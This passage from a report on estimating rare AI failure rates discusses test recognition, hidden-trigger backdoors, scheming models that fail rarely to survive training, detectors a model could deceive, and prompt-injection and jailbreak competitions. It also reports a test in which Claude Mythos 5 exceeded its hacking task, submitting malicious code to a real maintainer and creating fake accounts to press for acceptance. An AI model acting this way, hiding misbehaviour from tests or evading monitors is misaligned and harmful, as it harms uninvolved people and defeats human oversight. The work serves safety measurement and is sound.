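Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat experiment with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave less. These forecasts are accurate enough for a rough outside check, at least for chat.

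### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make any forecast of its failure rate too low. Replayed conversations contain few obvious clues that they are tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

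The model's written reasoning showed a similar difference. In 26.8% of scheming test cases, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

The near-equal rates of 5.4% and 5.1% show that GPT-5.2 could not tell real chats from simulated ones when it was given one transcript at a time. A more capable model, or one told what to look for, might still detect an outdated reference or an odd tool response.

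### The range that nobody has checked

Deployment Simulation needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can measure only failures that appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one example on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

Jones and colleagues can extend their line below this floor, but only by assuming that the tail is straight. They checked their worst-query forecasts on at most 90,000 prompts, all written by a model. Their largest simulated deployments, of 500,000 prompts, reused the same 100,000. Many of the elicitation probabilities they forecast were tiny, but the prompts themselves were no rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

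Neither method has therefore been checked against real outcomes for failures rarer than 1 in 200,000. For a service with a billion messages a day, that includes any failure that happens fewer than 5,000 times a day.

A developer could combine the methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones. The developer could eventually check the forecast against real use, since a failure that happens once in 10 million messages would occur about 100 times in a day with a billion messages. Those 100 failures would be hard to find, because the judge's false alarms could far outnumber them.

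## Estimating failure from a model's internals without finding an example

Stress testing, importance sampling and splitting can find a failure only if the tester can produce an input that causes it. Jones and colleagues can forecast failures nobody has seen, but they still need test prompts with a measurable chance of causing them. Some failures may have triggers that no tester can produce.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032. Until then it does exactly what its developers want, and afterwards something completely different. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles and feed them to the model. But a capable model might detect that the rest of the news doesn't fit the date, and keep behaving well.

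Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers hope to estimate such a risk from the model's weights and its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next).

### Randomising what the tester cannot fake

Suppose a model misbehaves only when three of its internal units are active together, and each unit responds to a different sign that the year is 2032, such as the name of the president. The tester doesn't know which name would be convincing, so he fills in the names and other details of test articles at random. If each unit is active in one article out of 10,000, and the three are independent, all three are active in one article out of a trillion. A million articles would almost certainly include no failures, but each unit would be active in about 100 of them. If the tester could see from the weights that the three units together cause the misbehaviour, he could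 multiply their frequencies to get the correct failure rate.

A probability of one in a trillion under the tester's distribution can still be dangerous, because in 2032 the three signs would appear together all the time. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the estimate need not be accurate to be useful. A harmless model is very unlikely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, so any sign that a model would take one deliberately distinguishes it from a harmless model. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if they had never seen the failure.

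The cryptographic function SHA-256 is a cleaner example. It turns any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen string. If failure means producing one particular string, a search would therefore find nothing. But we can still estimate the probability of failure as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

### Four methods on three small transformers

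*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular target token next. The models always picked the token with the highest logit (the score a model gives each possible next token), so only the prompt was random. Prompts came from eight reference distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits or English words in random order, and each distribution drew every token independently.

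For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, too little for direct sampling to give a useful estimate.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used gradients to estimate how changing a token in the prompt would affect the target's logit. One adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a Markov chain, which let it find combinations of tokens that make the target likely, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens of the prompt match.

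The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary prompts and extends it into the tail. The simpler one looks at how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. If the shortfall follows a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the target wins when the shortfall is five standard deviations below average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. (Wu and Hilton actually used a slightly more flexible formula.)

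The more elaborate method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, has five steps.

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations just before the last step, which turns them into logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Among all the points that would produce the target token, find the one closest to the average. If activations followed a bell curve, this would be the most likely failure in activation space.
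4. Split each recorded activation into a part a, which lies along the direction of that point, and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations, and count how many produce the target.

The estimate is

(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n²

With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion pairs. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can count the pairs without checking each one. It sorts the a values once, then looks up how many fall inside the interval for each b.

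Suppose that a is unusually large on 10 of 1,000 prompts, b is unusually large on 10 others, and the target requires both to be large. None of the 1,000 prompts produces the target, but 100 of the million ways to pair a value of a with a value of b do, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. That estimate is right if a and b are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If something in the model prevents a and b from ever being large together, the true probability is zero.

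### What the ranking implies

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. The one-position-at-a-time version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the Markov chain version did better on the larger ones, presumably because tokens interact more in larger models.

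The methods that searched for failing inputs did best, but every target token in the experiment had a measurable probability, so there were enough failing prompts that a guided search could plausibly find one. The experiment included no cases like the hash function or the 2032 trigger, so it can't show which approach would do better on them.

It doesn't show that activation extrapolation would catch the trigger, either. Quadratic logit decomposition only recombines activations from ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts activates the part of the model that responds to 2032, the recorded activations may contain no trace of it, in which case the estimate would miss the trigger, just as a search would. Hilton says the methods the centre hopes for would use the intermediate layers much more.

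### Estimates of zero

The ranking also depends on how one scores an estimate of zero. For a true probability P and an estimate E, Wu and Hilton used the loss

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no failing prompt, so Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates through a formula, ax^c + b, and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. Choosing these values requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester in practice would not have.

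Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the loss with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets users set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They then scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition did not, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

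They also introduced a method that applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the rescaled activations and draws a population from it. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so a score of zero or more means failure. Splitting depends on making small random changes to the highest-scoring cases. This is easy with activations because they are continuous, whereas changing even one word of a prompt can have a large effect.

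When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method, because overestimates seldom incur the largest penalties. Methods based on activations can therefore beat importance sampling on this benchmark when nobody uses the true answers to correct estimates of zero.

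The new estimates are still rough. The spread of errors from token to token ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and setting. The true values are uncertain too, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of 48%. More fundamentally, the sampler may reach activations that no actual prompt would produce, so the estimate could include failures that can't happen. Parulekar and Liu recommend checking it against tests on real inputs.

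### The matching sampling principle

Since these experiments, the Alignment Research Center has turned to theory. Its guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out. Suppose a tester wants to know a network's average output. Running it on N random inputs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output. The conjecture is that for every type of network there is an estimator that

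- takes the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which is no longer than roughly the weights themselves,
- needs about as much time as N runs of the network,
- has an expected squared error of at most σ²/N,
- is "mechanistic".

The explanation is a formal object that the estimator uses, and people may find it as unreadable as the weights. The full version of the principle requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many random questions about the same network, to prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer.

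The centre has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator may not assume that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because no reason has been found for the other inputs to behave the same way. This is the right approach, however perverse it looks, for a model that might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

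An estimator could satisfy the principle without providing any information about failures too rare to sample. Suppose the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure probability P is small. Then σ² is about P, and sampling has a squared error of about P/N. Always answering zero has a squared error of P², which is smaller than P/N whenever P is below 1/N.

The centre hopes that estimators good enough to match sampling everywhere will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the failure probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ from about 3 million samples, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

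### Results on random networks

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each unit receives a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such networks when their weights are random, without running them on any input.

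The inputs follow a bell curve, so the weighted sums that enter the first layer do too. If a ReLU unit receives a sum with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The outputs don't follow a bell curve, so the method describes them by their *cumulants*, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure the departure from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking higher orders takes more computation and usually gives a more accurate result.

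In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when there were four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed depth and a strict enough accuracy target, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers only polynomial activations, not ReLUs.

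They also tested rare events by estimating how often a unit's input in the last hidden layer exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the typical error was below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 1 in 50 million. This is the clearest evidence that a network's weights can be used to estimate the probability of an event too rare to sample, but the networks tested had random weights, which contain no hidden triggers.

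Trained networks are much harder to analyse, because training creates structure that the estimator has to account for. In 2025 the centre reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

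The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies random networks, but calls the ability to handle trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use. In the centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and giving it to an estimator. The centre's current public contest, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, is also about random networks.

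### How such an estimate differs from a proof

The small network from the section on verification shows the difference. Its units are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and a verifier can prove that their sum never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Suppose x is uniformly distributed over that range and an estimator treats a and b as independent. Each is positive half the time, so under this assumption both are positive a quarter of the time, and their sum exceeds 1.5 in an eighth of those cases. The estimated probability is therefore 1/32, or about 3%, while the true probability is zero.

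The same presumption can also make the estimate too low. If two units both compute ReLU(x), they both exceed 0.9 in 5% of cases, but the estimate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Such an estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Winer says that this kind of estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions are false.

In exchange, the estimator doesn't need a proof for every case. A verifier must rule out every coincidence, however improbable, so its bounds get looser with each layer. An estimator can assume there is no coincidence until someone points out a reason for one, such as a and b never being positive together. The centre conjectures that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason of this kind to find. Nobody has proved this, and a tester who sees only the estimate can't tell whether it leaves out such a reason.

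### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the centre, doubts that the approach can ever work on real language models. In *Low Probability Estimation*, a post that shares its title with Hilton's talk, he gives the example of estimating the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story can lead to those words in countless ways, and each sampled token changes what can follow. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what the internet contains. A long chain of reasoning would presumably raise the same difficulty.

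In principle, sampling is easy to include because the random draws can count as part of the input. But the estimator would still have to follow their effects through thousands of tokens and any programs the model runs. Hilton agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious" and says it is one reason the centre is working on general theory. The centre's other usual reply is that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows" about the probability. After a year there, Matolcsi still could not say what this means, except for a scheming model that has worked out the odds for its own plans, and extracting that figure would be a different problem.

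Another objection is that some of the relevant facts aren't in the weights. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in 8 prompts out of a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher. Winer proposes learning about the prompts from data and using mechanistic analysis only for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. That seems reasonable, but a limited sample of prompts gives poor estimates of how often rare combinations of properties occur.

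The estimate also needs a *catastrophe detector*, a program that decides whether an output counts as a catastrophe. The centre says in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that it does not know how to build a reliable one, and a model more capable than the detector could learn to deceive it. It replies that a model that deceives the detector almost every time could pass a test by sampling, but a good enough estimate would still pick up the rare failures. If the detector catches even one attempt in a trillion, developers could measure that probability and train the model to reduce it. This works only if training makes the attempts rarer, not just harder to detect. Matolcsi raises a similar worry about training against a flawed estimate.

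Some triggers may defeat even a randomised distribution. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A model could behave well until it sees those factors, and any distribution that a tester could write down today would give them an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would then be too small to use in training. According to Matolcsi, the centre acknowledges the problem but has not proposed a solution. Hilton suggests that a tester might define a distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs whose hash begins with many zeros, without being able to produce such an input, but existing estimators can't use a definition like this.

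Finally, someone could build a model whose weights obscure how it works. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient analysis of the scrambled version can reveal which one was scrambled. Winer accepts that analysing weights scrambled in this way would be hopeless in the worst case, and the centre plans to watch the training process instead and record each piece of structure as it forms. The centre hopes this would take no more compute than training itself. A developer could do it for its own models, but an outside tester who receives only the finished weights could not.

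## Attackers and models that recognise tests: when an average rate is not enough

Even a perfect estimator would give a failure probability only for one reference distribution. A common objection to tail estimates starts from this fact:

1. A failure probability describes inputs drawn from a stated distribution.
2. Some inputs come from people who want the system to fail and choose them for that purpose.
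3. The failure probability under ordinary use therefore does not describe those inputs.

The first premise is true by definition. It causes little trouble for aircraft, because gusts of wind don't change in response to an autopilot's design. The second premise holds only for some failures. People who want help with a weapon may choose their prompts carefully, but hardly anyone tries to make a chatbot produce a false citation, so an average over ordinary traffic is a fairly good measure of how often it invents facts.

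The conclusion is slightly too strong, because ordinary traffic already contains attackers. When Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, their sample could include attacks that people were trying on the previous model, but not attacks that people would develop against the new one.

The two failure rates can be very far apart. Let q(x) now be the probability of a prompt x among attackers, and suppose that no prompt is more than M times as common among attackers as in ordinary use. Then the attackers' failure rate is

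Σ f(x) q(x) ≤ Σ f(x) × M p(x) = M × P

If P is 1 in a billion and M is 1,000, attackers succeed at most once in a million attempts. But a prompt that someone has spent days refining might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ in ordinary use, which makes M so large that the bound is useless.

### Ten thousand attempts

In the simplest case, each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

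1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and 30,000 attempts raise it to 95%. A patient person with a simple program could make that many.

An attacker who learns as they go needs far fewer attempts. Suppose an attack has to get past four obstacles, and a random attempt has a one in ten chance of passing each. An attacker who learns nothing from failures will need about 10,000 attempts on average to pass all four. But if the attacker can see how far each attempt got and keep the part that worked, each obstacle takes about 10 attempts, and the whole attack takes about 40. For the same reason, splitting needs fewer samples to estimate how often rare failures happen. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker learns much less and may need closer to 10,000 attempts.

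With a rate limit of 100 attempts a day, a blind attacker with one account needs 100 days on average. If each failed attempt also carries a 1% risk of a ban, an account lasts about 100 attempts and has about a 1% chance of succeeding before it is banned. The attacker still needs about 10,000 attempts in total, but also about 100 accounts. The attacker who needs only 40 attempts will succeed on the first account about two times in three, so bans are much less effective against this more dangerous attacker. Neither rate limits nor bans work on a model whose weights the attacker has downloaded.

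### What large red-teaming exercises measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to mislead AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

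These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see an attack's result before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%.

Success rates also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Either the model was much weaker in some scenarios than in others, or participants concentrated on a few of them.

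The average rate no longer applied once somebody had found a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, that is a hundred times the success rate of a typical attempt. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a model with downloadable weights, worked on Opus 4.5, so attackers who practise on a weaker model to avoid a ban might not gain much.

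Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, as they would if attempts were independent draws with a fixed success rate. But a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so the steady rate is specific to that group of participants. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see more of the agent's situation than a real attacker usually can, but a more skilled group could still exceed those rates.

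In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 30% of the time. But with a selected set of attacks, ten queries were enough to reach a success rate of nearly 100% against most models.

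Other exercises measure how much effort attackers need. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme looked for a single strategy that would get a protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

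| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but one discovery is weak evidence. If its true rate had been the same as the previous generation's, participants would still have found one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The comparison also assumes that participants were equally skilled in each test and that the tests were equally hard, although the questions and bounties changed between tests.

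Hours of testing are no easier to interpret. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, but the person who found the vulnerability needed only 30. The total can also be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in an earlier exercise worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warns that their own reports may have inflated the figure.

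### What "none found" supports

No one in the bounty programme found a strategy that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. By the rule of three, 569,000 clean queries would put the success rate below about 5 in a million. That bound might well have held for the bounty participants' queries, but it did not apply to the experts'.

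Attackers' effort can count as a statistical sample under fairly strict conditions. Suppose a developer picks 100 people at random from a defined population of attackers, gives each of them 40 hours, and none succeeds. The developer can then be 95% confident that at most 3% of that population would succeed in 40 hours. The sample size is 100 people, not 4,000 hours or a million queries, because one person's attempts draw on the same skills and ideas. The result doesn't cover people who work for 400 hours. It also assumes that attackers work separately, but one person can post a working method online and raise everyone's chances.

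Bounty participants are volunteers, not a random sample of the attackers a developer is worried about, so a long search without a success doesn't put a numerical bound on what other attackers could do. It is still evidence that an attack is hard to find, especially if the participants had broken similar systems before.

Searches through records need the same caution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as severe. This doesn't prove that the wider scan catches most such incidents, because a scan that catches only 47% of them would still find all four 5% of the time. The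 four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may be poor evidence of how well the scan detects other kinds.

### Redwood's filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) measured both the average failure rate and the effort needed to find a failure. The study used a language model that continued fan fiction one sentence at a time, and it treated any new injury to a character as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A classifier checked each sentence, and the model generated replacements until the classifier accepted one.

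The filter reduced the rate of injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. The 0.003% estimate was based on two missed injuries in a test set of about 100,000 passages, and its 95% interval ran from zero to 0.007%. Ziegler and colleagues thought this interval was probably too narrow.

Ziegler and colleagues then paid people to write passages that would fool the classifier, and trained it on the results. In the final version of the study, they report that after this training, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes for people using a special editing tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes for people without it. The failure rate on ordinary passages did not measurably change from about one in tens of thousands. Even with a rate that low, someone using the tool could still find a failure every 26 minutes on average.

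Redwood Research later said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. One researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to construct a passage that the classifier rated as 99.9% likely to be harmless, even though a character's eyes explode in it and he dies. The team also suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the attacks it was trained on.

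Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the two measurements loosely correspond to two strategies open to a model that behaves well only to get through training. It could misbehave at random, rarely enough that testers would probably see nothing but often enough that failures would occur in the much heavier use after release. Tail estimates are designed for failures like these. Or it could wait for a clear sign that it was no longer being tested, as with the hidden triggers that the Alignment Research Center worries about.

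### When the model recognises the test

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it believes that it is in a test, and otherwise misbehaves with probability b. Let r be the share of test cases that it recognises as tests, and r′ the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Then

test rate = (1 − r) × b

deployment rate = (1 − r′) × b

If b is 1 in 1,000, r is 99% and r′ is 5%, the test rate is 1 in 100,000 and the deployment rate is 95 times higher. A larger test doesn't help, because it only measures the test rate more precisely. If the model recognises every test, the test rate is zero however large b is. The two rates agree when r and r′ are equal, so it matters that GPT-5.2 could hardly tell replayed chats from real ones.

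The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to deal with this problem after discovering in July 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its own cybersecurity tests, which had internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. Nine of them were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

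In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how common such behaviour is by running eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Each model had a hacking task with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

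| Model | Runs | Attacked | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
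| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This turned a single bad incident into a measured rate, but the rate applies only to situations like these. If one agent task in a million resembled them, Mythos 5 would attack in about 0.6 tasks per million. Nobody knows the real proportion. GPT-5.5's clean record is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if doing so had been easier.

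Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to better alignment. Recognition alone could explain Opus 5's 1% attack rate only if the model recognised about 98% of the tests and attacked as often as Mythos 5 in the rest. That is demanding but not absurd, since GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests when asked. Better training probably explains some of the fall, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

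A model's recognition that it is being tested can also make the measured failure rate too high. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and a model that believes its victims are imaginary may attack more readily than it would attack real people. But such statements are weak grounds for discounting an attack, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

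Asking a model about its situation is no substitute for watching what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in simulation from just before the attack, with as many as 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

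### Modelling the attackers

Defenders of tail estimates can reply that attackers have a distribution too. A developer could estimate how many attackers of each kind there are and how often each kind succeeds, then add up the expected successes. Suppose a service faces 100,000 casual attackers a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and 10 experts, each with a 30% chance. The developer would expect 1 success from the casual attackers and 3 from the experts.

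Such an estimate is credible for abuse such as spam or harassment. Attackers are numerous, their successes are often visible, and one success does limited damage, so the developer can learn from recent cases and update the estimate every week. The estimate is much less credible for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could be disastrous and the few capable groups have strong reasons to hide. If there are 30 experts in the example instead of 10, the expected number of successes rises from 4 to 10, and the developer may not be able to see the difference in the service's logs. Attackers also adapt to defences, so once a developer blocks the most common method, the old data describe an attack that people have stopped using.

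Modelling the attackers doesn't solve the problem of an AI system that recognises tests, because even realistic attacks can be run in an obviously artificial setting. To solve it, the developer has to make the tests hard for the system to distinguish from real use, and check this again for each new model.

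## Weighing a tail estimate when there is no proof

Suppose a developer estimates, without proof, that a new language model will give a harmful answer once in 100 million messages. Some people would refuse to release the model until someone proves it safe. Others would release it because they consider the rate low enough. Both positions depend on premises that are easy to miss.

### "There is no proof, so do not deploy"

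The case against deployment runs as follows:

1. Users will send inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Only a proof covers untested inputs.
3. Nobody has proved the model safe.
4. Developers should not deploy a system unless something covers the inputs it will receive.
5. The developer should therefore not deploy the model.

The first and third premises are true of every current chatbot. Whether the second is true depends on what "covers" means. A proof rules out failure on every input in a set, which no test can do. But if a random sample produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate for untested inputs from the same distribution.

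Real inputs don't come from the distribution used for the estimate, since users' habits change and attackers choose their prompts. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but proofs have the same weakness when they depend on assumptions about the world. For example, real aircraft turn, but Jeannin and colleagues proved their safe regions for ACAS X on the assumption that neither aircraft does.

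The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. ACAS X sometimes fails, so nobody can prove that it never does. Yet in the largest set of simulated encounters, it had 17% fewer near collisions than TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. An authority that insisted on proof would have kept the more dangerous system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, makes the general point that doing nothing is just one of the options. Whoever chooses among them must work with imprecise and disputed probabilities.

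The premise is more plausible if it applies only to harms from which nobody could recover, and only when little is lost by waiting. This narrower rule could cover a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not one that sometimes invents a citation. Even then, the developer needs strong reason to believe that the harm is extremely improbable, and a proof is only one way to get it.

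### "The rate is tolerable, so deploy"

The opposite argument also has a simple form:

1. Nobody can eliminate every failure.
2. The decision should therefore depend on the expected harm, which is the number of uses times the failure probability times the harm per failure.
3. At the estimated failure rate, the expected harm is tolerable.
4. The developer should therefore deploy the model.

The first premise is true of chatbots that sample their answers, but developers can still eliminate particular failures. British safety engineers try to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means making a cheap repair even when the failure rate is already tolerable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying reliability helps here too, because a developer who only follows a standard may overlook chances to reduce the risk.

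One objection to the second premise is that expected harm treats a thousand accidents with one death each as equal to one accident with a thousand deaths, though many people consider the single large accident worse. Language models make large accidents more likely, because millions of people use copies of the same model, and one newly discovered prompt can make all the copies fail on the same day. A defender of the premise can answer by giving large accidents extra weight in the sum. The FAA goes further in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on aircraft system safety, under which designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and ensure that the result is not catastrophic.

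Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of failure. At a billion messages a day, a rate of 1 in 100 million means ten failures a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working recipes for a nerve agent. The premise also treats the estimated rate as the true one, which is the argument's main weakness.

### Is a missing proof a warning sign?

Some people treat the lack of a proof as evidence that a system is dangerous. How strong this evidence is depends on the likelihood ratio:

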